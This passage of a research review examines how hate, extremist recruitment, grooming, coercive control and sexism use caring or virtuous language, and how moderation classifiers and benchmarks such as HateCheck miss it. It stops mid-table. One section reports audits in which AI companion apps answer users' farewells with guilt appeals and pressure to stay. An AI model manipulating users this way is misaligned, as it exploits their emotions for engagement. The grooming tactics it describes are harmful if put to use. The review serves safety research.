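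The purity label covers only the vice side, so the number doesn't show whether virtue language predicts hate. Part of the correlation also comes from the definitions. For example, a post that calls a minority "filth" both attacks their dignity and accuses them of impurity. Similarly, the researchers suggest that calls for violence get the harm label because they implicitly endorse harm. The machine-made labels don't seem to have created the effect, since hand-labelled posts gave nearly the same odds ratio for purity (14.6).

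The figure for calls for violence is even higher, at 53, but such calls are so rare that a typical user's post with only the harm label would have less than a 5% chance of containing one. A moderator who removed every post with that label would mostly remove posts that don't call for violence.

### Counting praise and accusation separately

Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, labelled virtues and vices separately in 3,000 tweets, 1,453 of them hateful, in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Annotators gave each tweet up to three of ten labels (a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations) and highlighted the words that justified each label.

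Hateful tweets carried vice labels far more often than virtue labels. For example, harm was much more common than care, and degradation was more common than purity. Almost all hateful tweets had at least one moral label. Some appealed to a virtue, such as loyalty or fairness, to justify hostility towards another group.

Portuguese and Persian tweets often accused people of unfairness or disloyalty as well as harm, while Italian and English tweets focused more on degradation and betrayal. These may not be cultural differences, because the tweets came from different events and debates. The Portuguese tweets date from the day in April 2020 when Brazil's justice minister resigned from Jair Bolsonaro's government, so talk of betrayal is to be expected. Many of the Italian tweets concern immigration or party politics. Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, so each moral label in the other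 languages reflects one person's judgement.

Vice labels were also common in harmless tweets. In the English and Persian sets, more non-hateful than hateful tweets accused someone of cheating. One harmless English example, "No one should suffer just because they're different", has the label "harm" because it condemns suffering instead of praising care. A classifier that learned to treat moral accusation as a sign of hate would flag posts like this.

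*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments on politicians' posts, half of them labelled hateful. The two annotators agreed on at least one moral label for 3,194 of the 3,500 hateful comments.

| Foundation | Hateful comments with the virtue label | Hateful comments with the vice label |
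|---|---|---|
| Care | 23 | 1,287 |
| Fairness | 18 | 1,200 |
| Loyalty | 96 | 72 |
| Authority | 7 | 291 |
| Purity | 40 | 1,094 |

Vice labels outnumber virtue labels by about 21 to 1. Loyalty is the only moral foundation that commenters praised more often than they accused anyone of violating. This fits theories that connect hatred with devotion to one's own group, but only 3% of these comments praised loyalty.

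The dataset's definition of hate is broad, though, covering any expression with a pejorative meaning and even a string of swear words. One comment labelled hateful reads, in translation, "Celebrating the death of millions of Jews? Stupid, disgusting." The writer seems to be condemning the celebration. The annotators took "stupid" as evidence of harm and "disgusting" as evidence of degradation, so some of the vice labels in the table probably reflect ordinary insults.

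How researchers collect hateful texts also affects the ratio. Most of the English tweets in *MFTCXplain* came from an older collection, and Trager and colleagues took only those that its annotators had already marked as offensive. This might have excluded a courteous post that asks loyal neighbours not to rent to foreigners, or fear speech, which warns of a group without openly insulting it. The 21 to 1 ratio therefore describes hate that people recognise as offensive. There could still be a large amount of hate written in the language of virtue, because the methods used to find hateful posts are likely to miss it.

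The counts show how many hateful comments praise loyalty, but not how likely a comment praising loyalty is to be hateful. Where hateful posts are rare, nearly all praise of loyalty would be harmless, even if such praise were somewhat more common in hateful posts.

Trager and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the annotators' job. They prompted GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, two 2024 models, to classify each tweet as hateful or not, name its moral values and pick out the words that expressed them. They tried a direct prompt, a prompt with four examples, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

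F1 scores for detecting hate ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, depending on the language and the prompt. For naming the moral values, they ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, and most were below 0.35. The scoring was generous, since a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any label the annotator had given. Neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. The words the models chose often overlapped little with those the annotators chose, especially in GPT-4o mini's answers for Portuguese.

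Both models are now well out of date, and for three of the four languages the standard was one annotator's opinion, which is weak evidence of the correct label. Skorski and Landowska's work on Claude showed how much a model's apparent error rate can depend on whose labels count as correct. The results also don't mean that the models missed moralised hate, since a model can recognise that a tweet is hateful without being able to say whether it concerns loyalty or authority. The hate scores cover all the hateful tweets in a language together, so we can't tell from them whether the models did worse on the few that praised a virtue.

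Kennedy and colleagues suggested that hate speech classifiers might improve if they took moral signals into account. Vargas and colleagues tested this by training a Portuguese language model to pay attention to words that annotators had highlighted as moral, but its F1 score for hate rose only from 0.903 to 0.911. They also asked GPT-4o mini to identify moral values while it judged whether a comment was hateful, which raised its score from 0.864 to 0.870. Giving it a definition of hate speech instead raised the score to 0.893. Llama 3.1 70B also improved far more with the definition than with moral analysis. However, these comments were full of insults, so moral analysis could add little.

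### Extremist messages and recruitment

People who recruit for violent movements have to appeal to their audience as well as denounce an enemy, so their texts are a likelier place to find praise. But much of their vocabulary is ordinary. Prentice and Taylor (2021), in *Poles Apart?*, compared four sets of English-language messages:

- 250 texts that explicitly advocated violence, from jihadist groups and their supporters
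- 250 articles from Middle Eastern news outlets
- 200 messages by Muslim clerics and forum users arguing against violence
- 50 statements by British officials against extremism

A program assigned every word to a category of meaning, such as "religion", "power relationship" or "safety/danger". The researchers tested whether each category was more common in some of the four sets of texts than in others. Of the 104 categories they could analyse, 27 showed no discernible difference between the sets. Only six were unusually common in the extremist messages alone, the same number as in the news articles alone.

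In the study, 60 of the categories varied across the sets, so it doesn't show that extremist texts are indistinguishable from the rest. Some of the shared categories, such as weather and furniture, have no obvious bearing on extremism. It matters more for moderation that extremists and the clerics who oppose them both used many words about religion, good and bad, and power. A search for extremism based on religious and moral vocabulary would therefore also find its opponents.

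When Prentice and Taylor read examples in context, they found that the two groups used similar words for different ends. Both used metaphors of cleansing: an extremist wrote that the sword does not "wipe off" hypocrisy, and a cleric wrote of "purifying one's soul". Both groups described Muslims as victims of outside aggression. They differed in whom they included in their own group, whom they resisted, and whether they accepted attacks on civilians. The extremist messages date from 1996 to 2009, before Islamic State's online propaganda, so the overlap might be larger or smaller in newer material.

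Earlier research that Prentice and Taylor cite found that extremist statements focus more on morality and religion than general English does. A sermon would differ from general English in much the same way, so comparing extremists with other people who discuss the same subjects is a harder test of whether this focus is distinctive to extremists.

*Psychology and morality of political extremists*, a study of American politics, compares the tweets of 10,000 users from the far-right "alt-right" and the far-left Antifa movement with those of 5,000 liberals and 5,000 conservatives. The extremists used more negative and less positive emotional language, but there was no evidence that they used more moral language than the other partisans. This fits Leader Maynard's view that ordinary politics is full of talk about virtue and vice.

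Agreement about morals may matter more for hate speech than the amount of moral talk. In *Hate speech on social media is fueled by users' shared values*, Miller (2021) describes research led by psychologist Mohammad Atari on Gab and a Reddit forum for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Users whose moral concerns closely matched those of the people around them posted more hate speech. This could be because agreement encourages hate, or because hateful people seek out others who agree with them.

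Atari's team also ran three experiments, which provide better evidence of causation. People who were led to believe that their group shared their moral views expressed stronger intentions to protect it, even by violence. American participants, for example, became more willing to "fight and die" for their country. Expressing that willingness in an experiment is very different from joining a violent group, and "fight and die" could describe a patriotic soldier as well as an extremist. Still, the experiments suggest why a recruiter might tell people that "we all care about the same things" before mentioning an enemy.

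The Gab and Twitter data show what users of far-right networks post in general, which may differ from what recruiters write. Praise for people who have carried out attacks could differ from both. A post that venerates a gunman as a "saint" holds that person up as an example to follow. It may contain no insult and no mention of the victims, and "saint" might count as praise of the sacred in a word list. Judging whether the post encourages another attack requires knowing who the "saint" is.

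Islamic State's propaganda can combine praise with open incitement. In *ISIS′ grammar of persuasion of hatred*, Fanani, Setiawan and colleagues (2020) analysed an article from the first issue of the group's magazine *Rumiyah* that urged readers to kill non-Muslims. None of its 64 main clauses was a direct command. The researchers classed 32 as statements of opinion and 23 as statements of fact, many of which quoted religious authorities. Another eight were statements that worked as instructions, for example by describing an obligation or a prohibition, and the last was a rhetorical question.

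Fanani and colleagues identified duty, moral appeal and appeal to authority among the ways an Islamic State article tries to persuade readers. The article presents fighting unbelievers as a duty that is "clear and established", and its rules about who may and may not be killed give it the tone of a legal or moral guide. A filter that looked only for commands would miss it, even though its wording is blunt and its title states that shedding a non-Muslim's blood is permitted. A single article can't show how often Islamic State wrote this way.

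*Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* (Cohen, Leong and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of martyr story in the group's videos. In the "Social martyr" story, a good Muslim fulfils a religious duty to protect a community under attack. In the "Heroic martyr" story, which is closer to an action film, an ordinary person discovers their true potential by doing something extraordinary, and religion plays a smaller part.

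The social story appeals to care, loyalty and duty, which word lists are built to detect, while the heroic story appeals to courage and self-fulfilment. None of the standard moral foundations is about courage, so a moral-language detector could miss the heroic story in the same way as Nazi praise of hardness.

Earlier work summarised by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the heroic and social stories attract different people. In a survey, American-born converts to Islam and Americans born into Muslim families found the heroic videos more persuasive than immigrants from Muslim countries did. In court records of people charged in the United States over their activities as Islamic State members, converts more often gave motives that fit the heroic story, while people born into Muslim families more often gave motives that fit the social one. These records are more informative about recruitment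 than laboratory ratings because they cover people who did try to support the group, but defendants may give whatever motive they think will help them in court.

In their own experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed four videos of each kind to people in a brain scanner. Afterwards, 34 participants rated how far each video "would help the militant group recruit", and they rated the heroic videos as more effective. Ratings of heroic videos were higher when activity in a brain region associated with reward rose and fell in step with that of other viewers. Ratings of social videos were linked in the same way to regions that people use to think about other people's minds. The researchers call these results exploratory. Participants were predicting the effect on others, not reporting whether the videos had persuaded them. Any difference between the eight videos could also come from music, editing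 or language as well as from the kind of virtue they praised.

### When moral words attract hate

Moral language can also be connected with hate when the person using it isn't hateful. Solovev and Pröllochs (2022), in *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, collected 691,234 tweets from 2021 by members of the US Congress, television news staff and activists, along with about 35.5 million replies. They used a word list to count moral words in the original tweets and a trained classifier to estimate the share of replies that were hateful.

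| Author of the tweet | Average share of hateful replies | Rise in odds of a hateful reply for each extra moral word | Rise for each extra moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 3.26% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| News staff | 2.11% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Activists | 1.61% | 16.5% | 20.6% |

Moral-emotional words carry both a moral judgement and an emotion. Purely emotional words made almost no difference. The rises are in odds, and they are modest in absolute terms. If 3.26% of the replies to a politician's tweet would otherwise be hateful, one more moral word corresponds to about 3.6%, or roughly one extra hateful reply in every 300.

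Solovev and Pröllochs counted the moral words in one person's tweet and the hate in other people's replies, so their result doesn't show that people who moralise are hateful. If an activist tweets that gay teenagers deserve protection and gets slurs in reply, that tweet adds to the measured link between moral language and hate, even though its author is defending the people under attack. Hateful replies might also come from the author's supporters, aimed at a third group, and the main figures don't separate these cases. They also don't separate virtue words from vice words, so praise of care and accusations of cruelty count alike.

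The study is observational, and the subject of a tweet could explain some of the pattern. A post about abortion probably contains more moral words than a post about a road opening, and it would probably attract more abuse however its author phrased it. The researchers controlled for the length, complexity and emotional wording of tweets and for stable differences between authors, but those controls don't hold the subject constant. Their hate classifier also had a balanced accuracy of only 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50.

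*Hate Speech in the Political Discourse on Social Media* (2022) finds that replies to American politicians on Twitter were especially likely to be hateful when the politician was a woman, a white Republican, or a Democrat of colour. A moderation system that treated hateful replies as evidence against the original post would penalise some politicians for the abuse they receive.

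## Caring and protective language in abuse and manipulation

In hateful and extremist texts, praise mostly goes to the speaker's own side. People who groom children, control a partner or defraud someone direct kind words at the victim, usually in private, so the evidence comes mostly from the few conversations that police or volunteers have collected.

### Praise and trust in grooming conversations

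*Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments* (Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam, 2016) analysed 24 online chats between adult men and volunteers posing as children. The volunteers worked for the Perverted Justice Foundation, a US non-profit that publishes such chats once the man has been convicted and had published 593 by November 2014. The researchers chose eight volunteers at random, took three chats from each (about 75,000 words in all), and coded the men's messages by function.

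After making contact, the men built trust, introduced sexual talk, isolated the child from other people and tested how far the child would comply. Trust-building included praise, small talk and questions about hobbies and relationships, and was more frequent than any other activity, including requests to meet.

Most of the praise was for the child's looks or personality, especially maturity. Praise also helped to isolate the child. Some compliments presented the relationship as unique, and men who gave more praise also made more attempts to separate the child emotionally from family and friends. A few compliments were for keeping the relationship secret, which rewards secrecy as if it were loyalty. Some men also expressed the caution one would expect from the child, for example by bringing up safety. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues class this as a way of testing compliance, but a parent might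 give the same advice.

Trust-building correlated with isolation (r = 0.56), requests to meet (0.53) and sexual talk (0.48). These figures are based on counts, which could all be higher in longer chats. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since sexual talk, isolation and requests to meet did not correlate with one another. With only 24 chats, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

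Not every groomer relied on warmth. The men who used the most explicit sexual language did less trust-building. They were also younger, with an average age of 27, compared with 41 for the men who used the least.

A follow-up study, *cause ur special* (Lorenzo-Dus and Izura, 2017), examined 1,269 compliments in 68 chats from the same foundation, grouped by the time between the first and last message.

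| Time from first to last message | Compliments per chat | Share that were sexual | Share that were non-sexual praise of personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 6.4 | 57.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 to 11 hours | 18.4 | 45.6% | 15.6% |
| Over 12 hours | 37.9 | 37.3% | 26.4% |

Men in the slowest group praised the child's personality in non-sexual terms about ten times each on average, while men in the fastest group did so less than once. Lorenzo-Dus and Izura point out that prevention software mainly looks for sexual language, so it would miss most of the compliments in the slower chats. In one chat, a non-sexual compliment came just before a run of sexual messages and another just after it. Neither compliment on its own contained much that a filter would flag.

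But compliments on physical appearance made up between 44% and 59% of this praise, depending on the group, and they aren't virtue language, because telling someone they are pretty doesn't praise a value or a good trait. The chats are therefore better evidence that groomers use warmth than that they use moral words.

Researchers also disagree about whether the warmth is false. In *An investigation of the linguistic and deceptive characteristics of online grooming types*, Broome, Izura and Davies (2024) analysed 57 chats from the foundation, sorted by whether the man seemed to want intimacy, wanted sex or adapted to the child's responses. They conclude that men of all three types built "positive/authentic" bonds with their targets. They based this on automated scoring of the men's vocabulary, which can show that a message resembles honest writing but not what its author felt. As with political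 virtue talk, a sincere author can do as much harm as an insincere one.

In all three studies, the "children" were adult volunteers, so the findings might not apply to chats with real children. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus (2025), in *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk*, used 75 chats with real children, supplied by UK police. They also describe a 2023 comparison that coded groomers' messages in the whole US collection and in police chats with real children. The main tactics had similar relative frequencies in both, so the volunteers' chats are probably a fair guide to what groomers write, though this is less certain for groomers who are never caught.

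Evans and Lorenzo-Dus took the 20 most frequent content words from each side of the 75 conversations, found the words that tended to appear near them, and sorted the resulting pairs by how they were used in context. The two sides were similar. Pairs about particular topics made up 44% of the groomers' total and 41% of the children's, and pairs that managed the relationship, for instance by building trust or apologising, made up 20% and 21%.

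Among the pairs used to manage the conversation, openings were more common for groomers (25% compared with 11%) and closings were more common for children (42% compared with 32%), which fits a pattern of adults pursuing and children trying to leave. Only the groomers' pairs included remarks and questions about what either person was doing at that moment. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus interpret these as a way of monitoring the child, though friends often ask each other the same thing.

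None of these studies includes a comparison group of harmless conversations between adults and teenagers, such as chats with an aunt or a football coach. Comparing groomers with the children they talk to isn't a good substitute, because people in the same conversation tend to share its subject and often its style. So although we know a fair amount about how groomers use praise, we know very little about how much it differs from other people's praise.

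### Concern, love and charity as means of control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which someone, often a partner, takes over another person's daily life by monitoring them, restricting their money or cutting them off from friends. The controlling person can present each restriction as concern. "Text me when you get home so I know you're safe" is an ordinary message between friends, but it is a threat to a woman whose partner rages at her whenever she is ten minutes late. He may never have put the threat in writing, though an interview with her or a police file can show how he has behaved before.

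Fraudsters who appeal to love, faith or charity also make requests that would be unremarkable from someone else. A man who has courted a widow online for months may ask for help with a hospital bill, and a bogus church appeal may copy a real one word for word. The fraudsters lie about who is asking and where the money will go. Real and fraudulent appeals can both praise generosity, so such praise does not help tell them apart.

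Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that safety systems should look for what a message does, such as asking for secrecy, extracting payment or isolating someone. They expect these acts to be easier to recognise across languages than any list of harmful words. They couldn't test the idea on grooming, coercion or scams because they know of no public dataset with contrast pairs for any of them.

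*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labelled 4,000 film dialogues for the manipulator's technique and the weakness it exploited in the victim. In its tests, language models had trouble detecting manipulation, and further training on existing toxicity and mental-health datasets did not solve the problem. This may be because manipulation often contains nothing that a toxicity dataset would label as toxic.

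Anyone can study film dialogue without intruding on a victim, but screenwriters write manipulation so that an audience will notice it. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) makes a similar objection and instead uses conversations among several people on reality television. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from online videos, with the hesitations and interruptions of everyday speech. Both sources are closer to real life than film, but people on reality television know they are on camera, and few abusers post videos of what they say to a partner at home.

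The definition of manipulation also makes it hard to label. The online video dataset defines it as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state "for the manipulator's benefit". A mother who talks her frightened son into seeing a doctor influences his state of mind too, but for his benefit. An annotator with a short transcript often has to guess who benefits. The MentalManip labels describe techniques and weaknesses instead of moral wording, so they don't show how often manipulators appeal to care or duty.

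### Benevolent sexism

A man who controls his wife "for her own protection" can draw on a wider belief that women in general need it. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske named this belief benevolent sexism in 1996. Their theory pairs it with hostile sexism in three areas, which Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, summarise as follows:

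| Area | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Women need men's authority. | Men should cherish and protect women. |
| Differences between the sexes | Men are more competent in public life. | Women are purer, more moral and more nurturing. |
| Heterosexuality | Women use sex to manipulate men. | A man is incomplete without a woman's love. |

Moral foundations theory also deals with protection and purity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people in which benevolent sexism had a weak-to-moderate correlation with valuing authority. Benevolent sexism can be as restrictive as hostile sexism. For example, the claim that women are too pure for politics can keep them out of it. But wanting to protect a particular woman from a particular danger isn't benevolent sexism, which involves claims about women as a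 group that imply dependence or a narrower role.

Khursheed and colleagues looked for both forms in British parliamentary debates on women's right to vote and hold office. They searched the House of Commons record for terms such as "women's suffrage" and found 6,531 speeches from 1809 to 2004. They gave each one to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to five speeches before and after it. The model classified 2,942 as relevant and labelled each of these for the speaker's position and for hostile and benevolent sexism. It had to support every sexism label with a quotation from the speech.

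| Speaker's position on women's rights | Speeches | Hostile only | Benevolent only | Both forms | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 2,167 | 2% | 17% | 2% | 79% |
| Against | 570 | 20% | 11% | 24% | 46% |
| Mixed | 205 | 8% | 29% | 20% | 43% |

Sexism appeared in 30% of the relevant speeches, and benevolent sexism (706 speeches) was more common than hostile sexism (392). These figures are probably too low, since the model missed about half of the sexist speeches that two human annotators identified in a sample of 300.

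Opponents of women's rights often used praise of women as a reason to exclude them. In 1872 the MP Beresford Hope argued that the qualities that made women "the solace of our homes" made them unfit for political life. Supporters could also combine praise with restriction. In 1867 Sir George Bowyer backed votes for women, but thought it indecorous for them to appear at the hustings and proposed that they use voting papers instead.

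Opponents' speeches were more likely to contain benevolent sexism, but supporters gave nearly four times as many speeches. The percentages in the table imply that, of the 706 speeches with benevolent sexism, supporters gave roughly 410 and opponents about 200. Someone who took benevolent sexism as a sign of opposition to women's rights would therefore misjudge most of these speeches.

Tone is also a poor guide to benevolent sexism in the speeches. A sentiment classifier rated 77% of the speeches containing it as negative, close to the 87% for hostile sexism. Flattery of women could take up only a sentence or two of a long, negative speech, so a search for cheerful or admiring speeches would miss most of it.

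Hostile sexism fell from 60% of sexist speeches in 1870–1899 to under a third after 1929, while benevolent sexism appeared in at least 74% throughout. Open contempt may have become less acceptable in Parliament sooner than protective language did. The change in subject may also have contributed, because hardly anyone was still arguing against votes for women by 1950. MPs are unusually careful speakers, so the rates don't carry over to social media or private life.

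### Eating-disorder communities

Some online communities promote anorexia as a lifestyle instead of treating it as an illness. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* that members avoid moderation by using coded language or by "passing off material as wellness content". They did not measure how often this happens, and they explain that harmful posts are hard to identify because so much depends on context.

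The dataset includes 2.6 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023, 14,816 TikTok videos, and several hundred thousand Reddit posts and comments. On Twitter, hashtags that promote eating disorders linked to mainstream ones such as "diet" and "weightloss", so someone looking for ordinary diet advice could come across them. These links don't prove that people were disguising harmful content, because people also add popular hashtags to reach a larger audience, and some may use both kinds to warn others.

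Kindness can help or harm members of these communities. Original posts on Twitter expressed more sadness, fear and anger than posts in most other communities, while replies expressed more joy and love. Lerman and colleagues see this as emotional support, which can keep people in a group even when it harms them. Members may also ask one another to hold them to their weight-loss goals, and someone who agrees is acting as a loyal friend but also making the illness worse. The emotion scores don't distinguish this kind of support from comfort that helps someone through a bad night.

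Toxicity scores are no better at detecting the harm. The researchers found that Detoxify, a widely available toxicity classifier, often flagged people who criticised pro-anorexia content, because they swore and used insults. A filter based on these scores could remove an angry critic's post and leave up a gentle one that encourages starvation.

### Guilt appeals in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversations with an AI character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Many of these apps earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how they respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a character and then send a farewell. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was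 manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Without Flourish, a wellness app, an average of 37.4% of replies from the other five apps were manipulative. These replies used several tactics, many of which don't appeal to care. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Others hinted at something the user would miss or described the character physically holding the user back. The closest to a moral appeal was "emotional neglect", in which a reply implied that the user would hurt the character by leaving. It appeared in 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

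De Freitas and colleagues argue that some companion apps exploit the moment when a user says goodbye. Flourish was the only app in their audit that did not, so the audit is weak evidence that business incentives explain the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply could come from the role a character's creator wrote rather than from a company's decision to keep users from leaving. In either case, the reply may make a user feel guilty about logging off.

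The researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 character for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and got either a neutral reply or one that used a tactic from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting. Across the experiments, manipulative replies increased activity after the farewell by up to 14 times. This effect was explained by curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some people may have kept typing in order to object, so a longer chat doesn't show that an appeal to their kindness worked. The researchers doubted that people would feel much guilt towards a character they had just met, but someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might respond differently.

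### What sender, recipient and history add

"You're leaving already?" is friendly when a party host says it, but De Freitas and colleagues classed replies of this kind as manipulative because they came straight after a clear farewell and pressed the user to stay. Sabadin and colleagues give a starker example, in which an unknown adult asks a 13-year-old not to tell a parent about their chats, and the child's older sibling sends the same words about a surprise present. A reader can tell the two requests apart only by looking at the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation.

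A hypothetical example shows how much this information matters. Suppose a service carries 100,000 conversations between adults and children, and 100 of them involve grooming. The adult praises the child's maturity in 80 of those 100 conversations and in 5% of the rest, which adds 4,995 harmless conversations. Such praise is 16 times as common in grooming as elsewhere, but fewer than 2% of the conversations that contain it involve grooming.

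Suppose the service flags a conversation only if the adult is also a stranger to the child and has asked for secrecy. It might still flag 60 of the 80 grooming conversations and 25 of the harmless ones, so about 70% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 40 of the 100 groomers, including any who had not yet asked for secrecy.

Information about the sender can come from outside a single conversation. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues cite research showing that many groomers pursue several children at once. Caring relatives don't send the same compliments to dozens of teenagers they have never met, so an account's pattern of contacts may be more informative than anything in one chat. The recipient matters too, because a compliment on someone's maturity means something different to a child than to a colleague. The recipient's replies can also help, since repeated attempts to end the conversation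 may be a warning sign even when every message from the adult is kind.

Conversation history helps only if the system looks for the right pattern in it. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues describe an influential earlier model of online grooming that has six stages, beginning with friendship and reaching sexual topics only at the fifth. In the chats they studied, however, the tactics overlapped, and men tested the child's compliance from the start. Some of the chats that Lorenzo-Dus and Izura studied lasted less than twenty minutes. A system that waited for the stages to occur in order could flag the grooming too late or not at all.

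Even people with plenty of context can disagree about how to interpret protective language. In the parliamentary study, the two annotators each spent about 40 hours on the sample of 300 speeches and could read up to five speeches before and after each one, but they agreed only moderately on which speeches were sexist.

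## Benchmark tests on harmful text without hostile words

Grooming and coercion mostly happen in private, but people also attack whole groups in public posts that contain no slur or insult. To measure how often moderation software misses this harm, researchers have collected such posts and written test sentences that imitate them.

### Fear speech

Fear speech warns that a group threatens one's own people. Antoine Buyse defined it in 2014 as expression intended to instil existential fear of an ethnic or religious group. A writer can present the warning as care for children or loyalty to the nation, without insulting anyone.

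Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) carried out the first large study of fear speech, *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*. They monitored more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics from August 2018 to August 2019 and selected Hindi and English messages that mentioned Muslims. Three annotators judged each message, and by majority vote they classed 1,142 of 4,782 distinct messages as fear speech. One of these falsely claims that Iran split from India in 1378, warns that three Indian states are about to become Islamic, and urges readers to pass the message on.

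Perspective API gave the fear speech an average toxicity score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for hate speech against Muslims. The comparison is loose because the hate speech was only 155 tweets from another dataset. The WhatsApp messages averaged 500 words, so if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, their scores mostly reflect how the messages began.

The fear speech was close in average toxicity to the other WhatsApp messages about Muslims, which are a better comparison. Saha and colleagues also tested a list of hateful words used in India and an existing hate speech model. The list had an F1 score of 0.53 and the model 0.49, averaged over the two classes (fear speech and everything else), while random guessing would score about 0.47. The best model they trained for the task reached an AUC of 0.83, but only about half of the messages it flagged were fear speech. These figures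 describe what such tools would have missed, not what WhatsApp's moderation let through, because messages are encrypted and the company can't read them.

The researchers suggest that India's strict laws against hate speech encourage people to write fear speech instead. Evasion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since fear speech is also common on Gab, where moderation is lax. For *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (March 2023), Saha, Garimella and colleagues had annotators label about 10,000 Gab posts from 2016 to 2018. The annotators marked around 1,800 as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech. One typical fear speech post, which contains no abusive words, describes migrants crossing Mexico as "an invading force" and calls for the military to stop them.

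Perspective's average score was 0.51 for fear speech, 0.69 for hate speech and 0.47 for normal posts. Averages alone don't give a miss rate, but a threshold low enough to catch most of the fear speech would probably catch many normal posts too. Gerard, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline*, found a similar gap when they ran the toxicity classifier Detoxify on the same collection. Fear speech averaged 0.46, just below the 0.5 at which they counted a post as toxic, and hate speech averaged 0.65. Posts that explicitly dehumanised a group averaged 0.81.

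Fear speech seems to spread further than crude abuse, so missing it may matter more. The Gab users who posted the most fear speech had more followers than those who posted the most hate speech. A slightly larger share of the fear speech posters' followers (21% compared with 18%) never posted either kind.

The posts behind these results are at least seven years old, and the classifiers predate current language models. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on six propaganda techniques in news articles. None beat the strongest specialised model overall, but GPT-4 beat an older specialised model at finding appeals to fear. This is only indirect evidence about fear speech, because an appeal to fear in a news article needn't target an ethnic or religious group.

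### HateCheck's contrast pairs

Real posts differ in length, topic and style, so it is hard to tell why a classifier misses one and catches another. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses short sentences written as tests. The team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then chose 29 types of test, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people.

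Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts to a group's name or to a violent verb will misclassify one sentence in such a pair.

The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a cut-off of 0.5. They also tested two BERT models, an older kind of language model, that they had trained on labelled tweets. The table shows how often each system missed hateful sentences and how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones.

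| Type of sentence | Example | Perspective | Two BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, explicit | "[Group] are disgusting." | 4% | 11%, 16% |
| Hateful, implicit | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | 15% | 29%, 39% |
| Harmless, praise | "I love [group]." | 46% | 78%, 47% |
| Harmless, negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 96% | 87%, 88% |
| Harmless, quotes hate to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 84% | 73%, 67% |

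All three systems missed more hate when it was implicit, but they made far more mistakes on the harmless contrast sentences. A fourth system, the commercial tool SiftNinja, wrongly flagged only 13% of the harmless sentences but missed 91% of the hateful ones, including every implicit one.

HateCheck can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one type of test shows only the absence of that particular weakness. The test sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so they can't test whether a classifier detects an argument that builds over several paragraphs, as the arguments in the WhatsApp messages do.

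### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent systems with HateCheck and its successor, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022). The successor covers ten more languages, with 27 types of test in each (25 in Mandarin), which native-speaking experts wrote or validated. For each language, the researchers took about 140 implicitly hateful statements and about 900 harmless sentences that share wording with hate, such as counterspeech. They ran the slower guard models on all the hateful statements, but in nine languages they ran them on only a sample of about 420 harmless sentences.

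The simplest of the five systems was a keyword list that flags any text containing a listed word. The others were a toxicity classifier trained on fourteen languages, two versions of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters), and PolyGuard, a guard model trained on seventeen languages. The researchers counted only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdict as a flag. When they also counted "controversial", the smaller version flagged 78–85% of harmless sentences in ten of the languages.

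These are the results for English:

| System | Implicit hate missed | Harmless sentences flagged | AUC |
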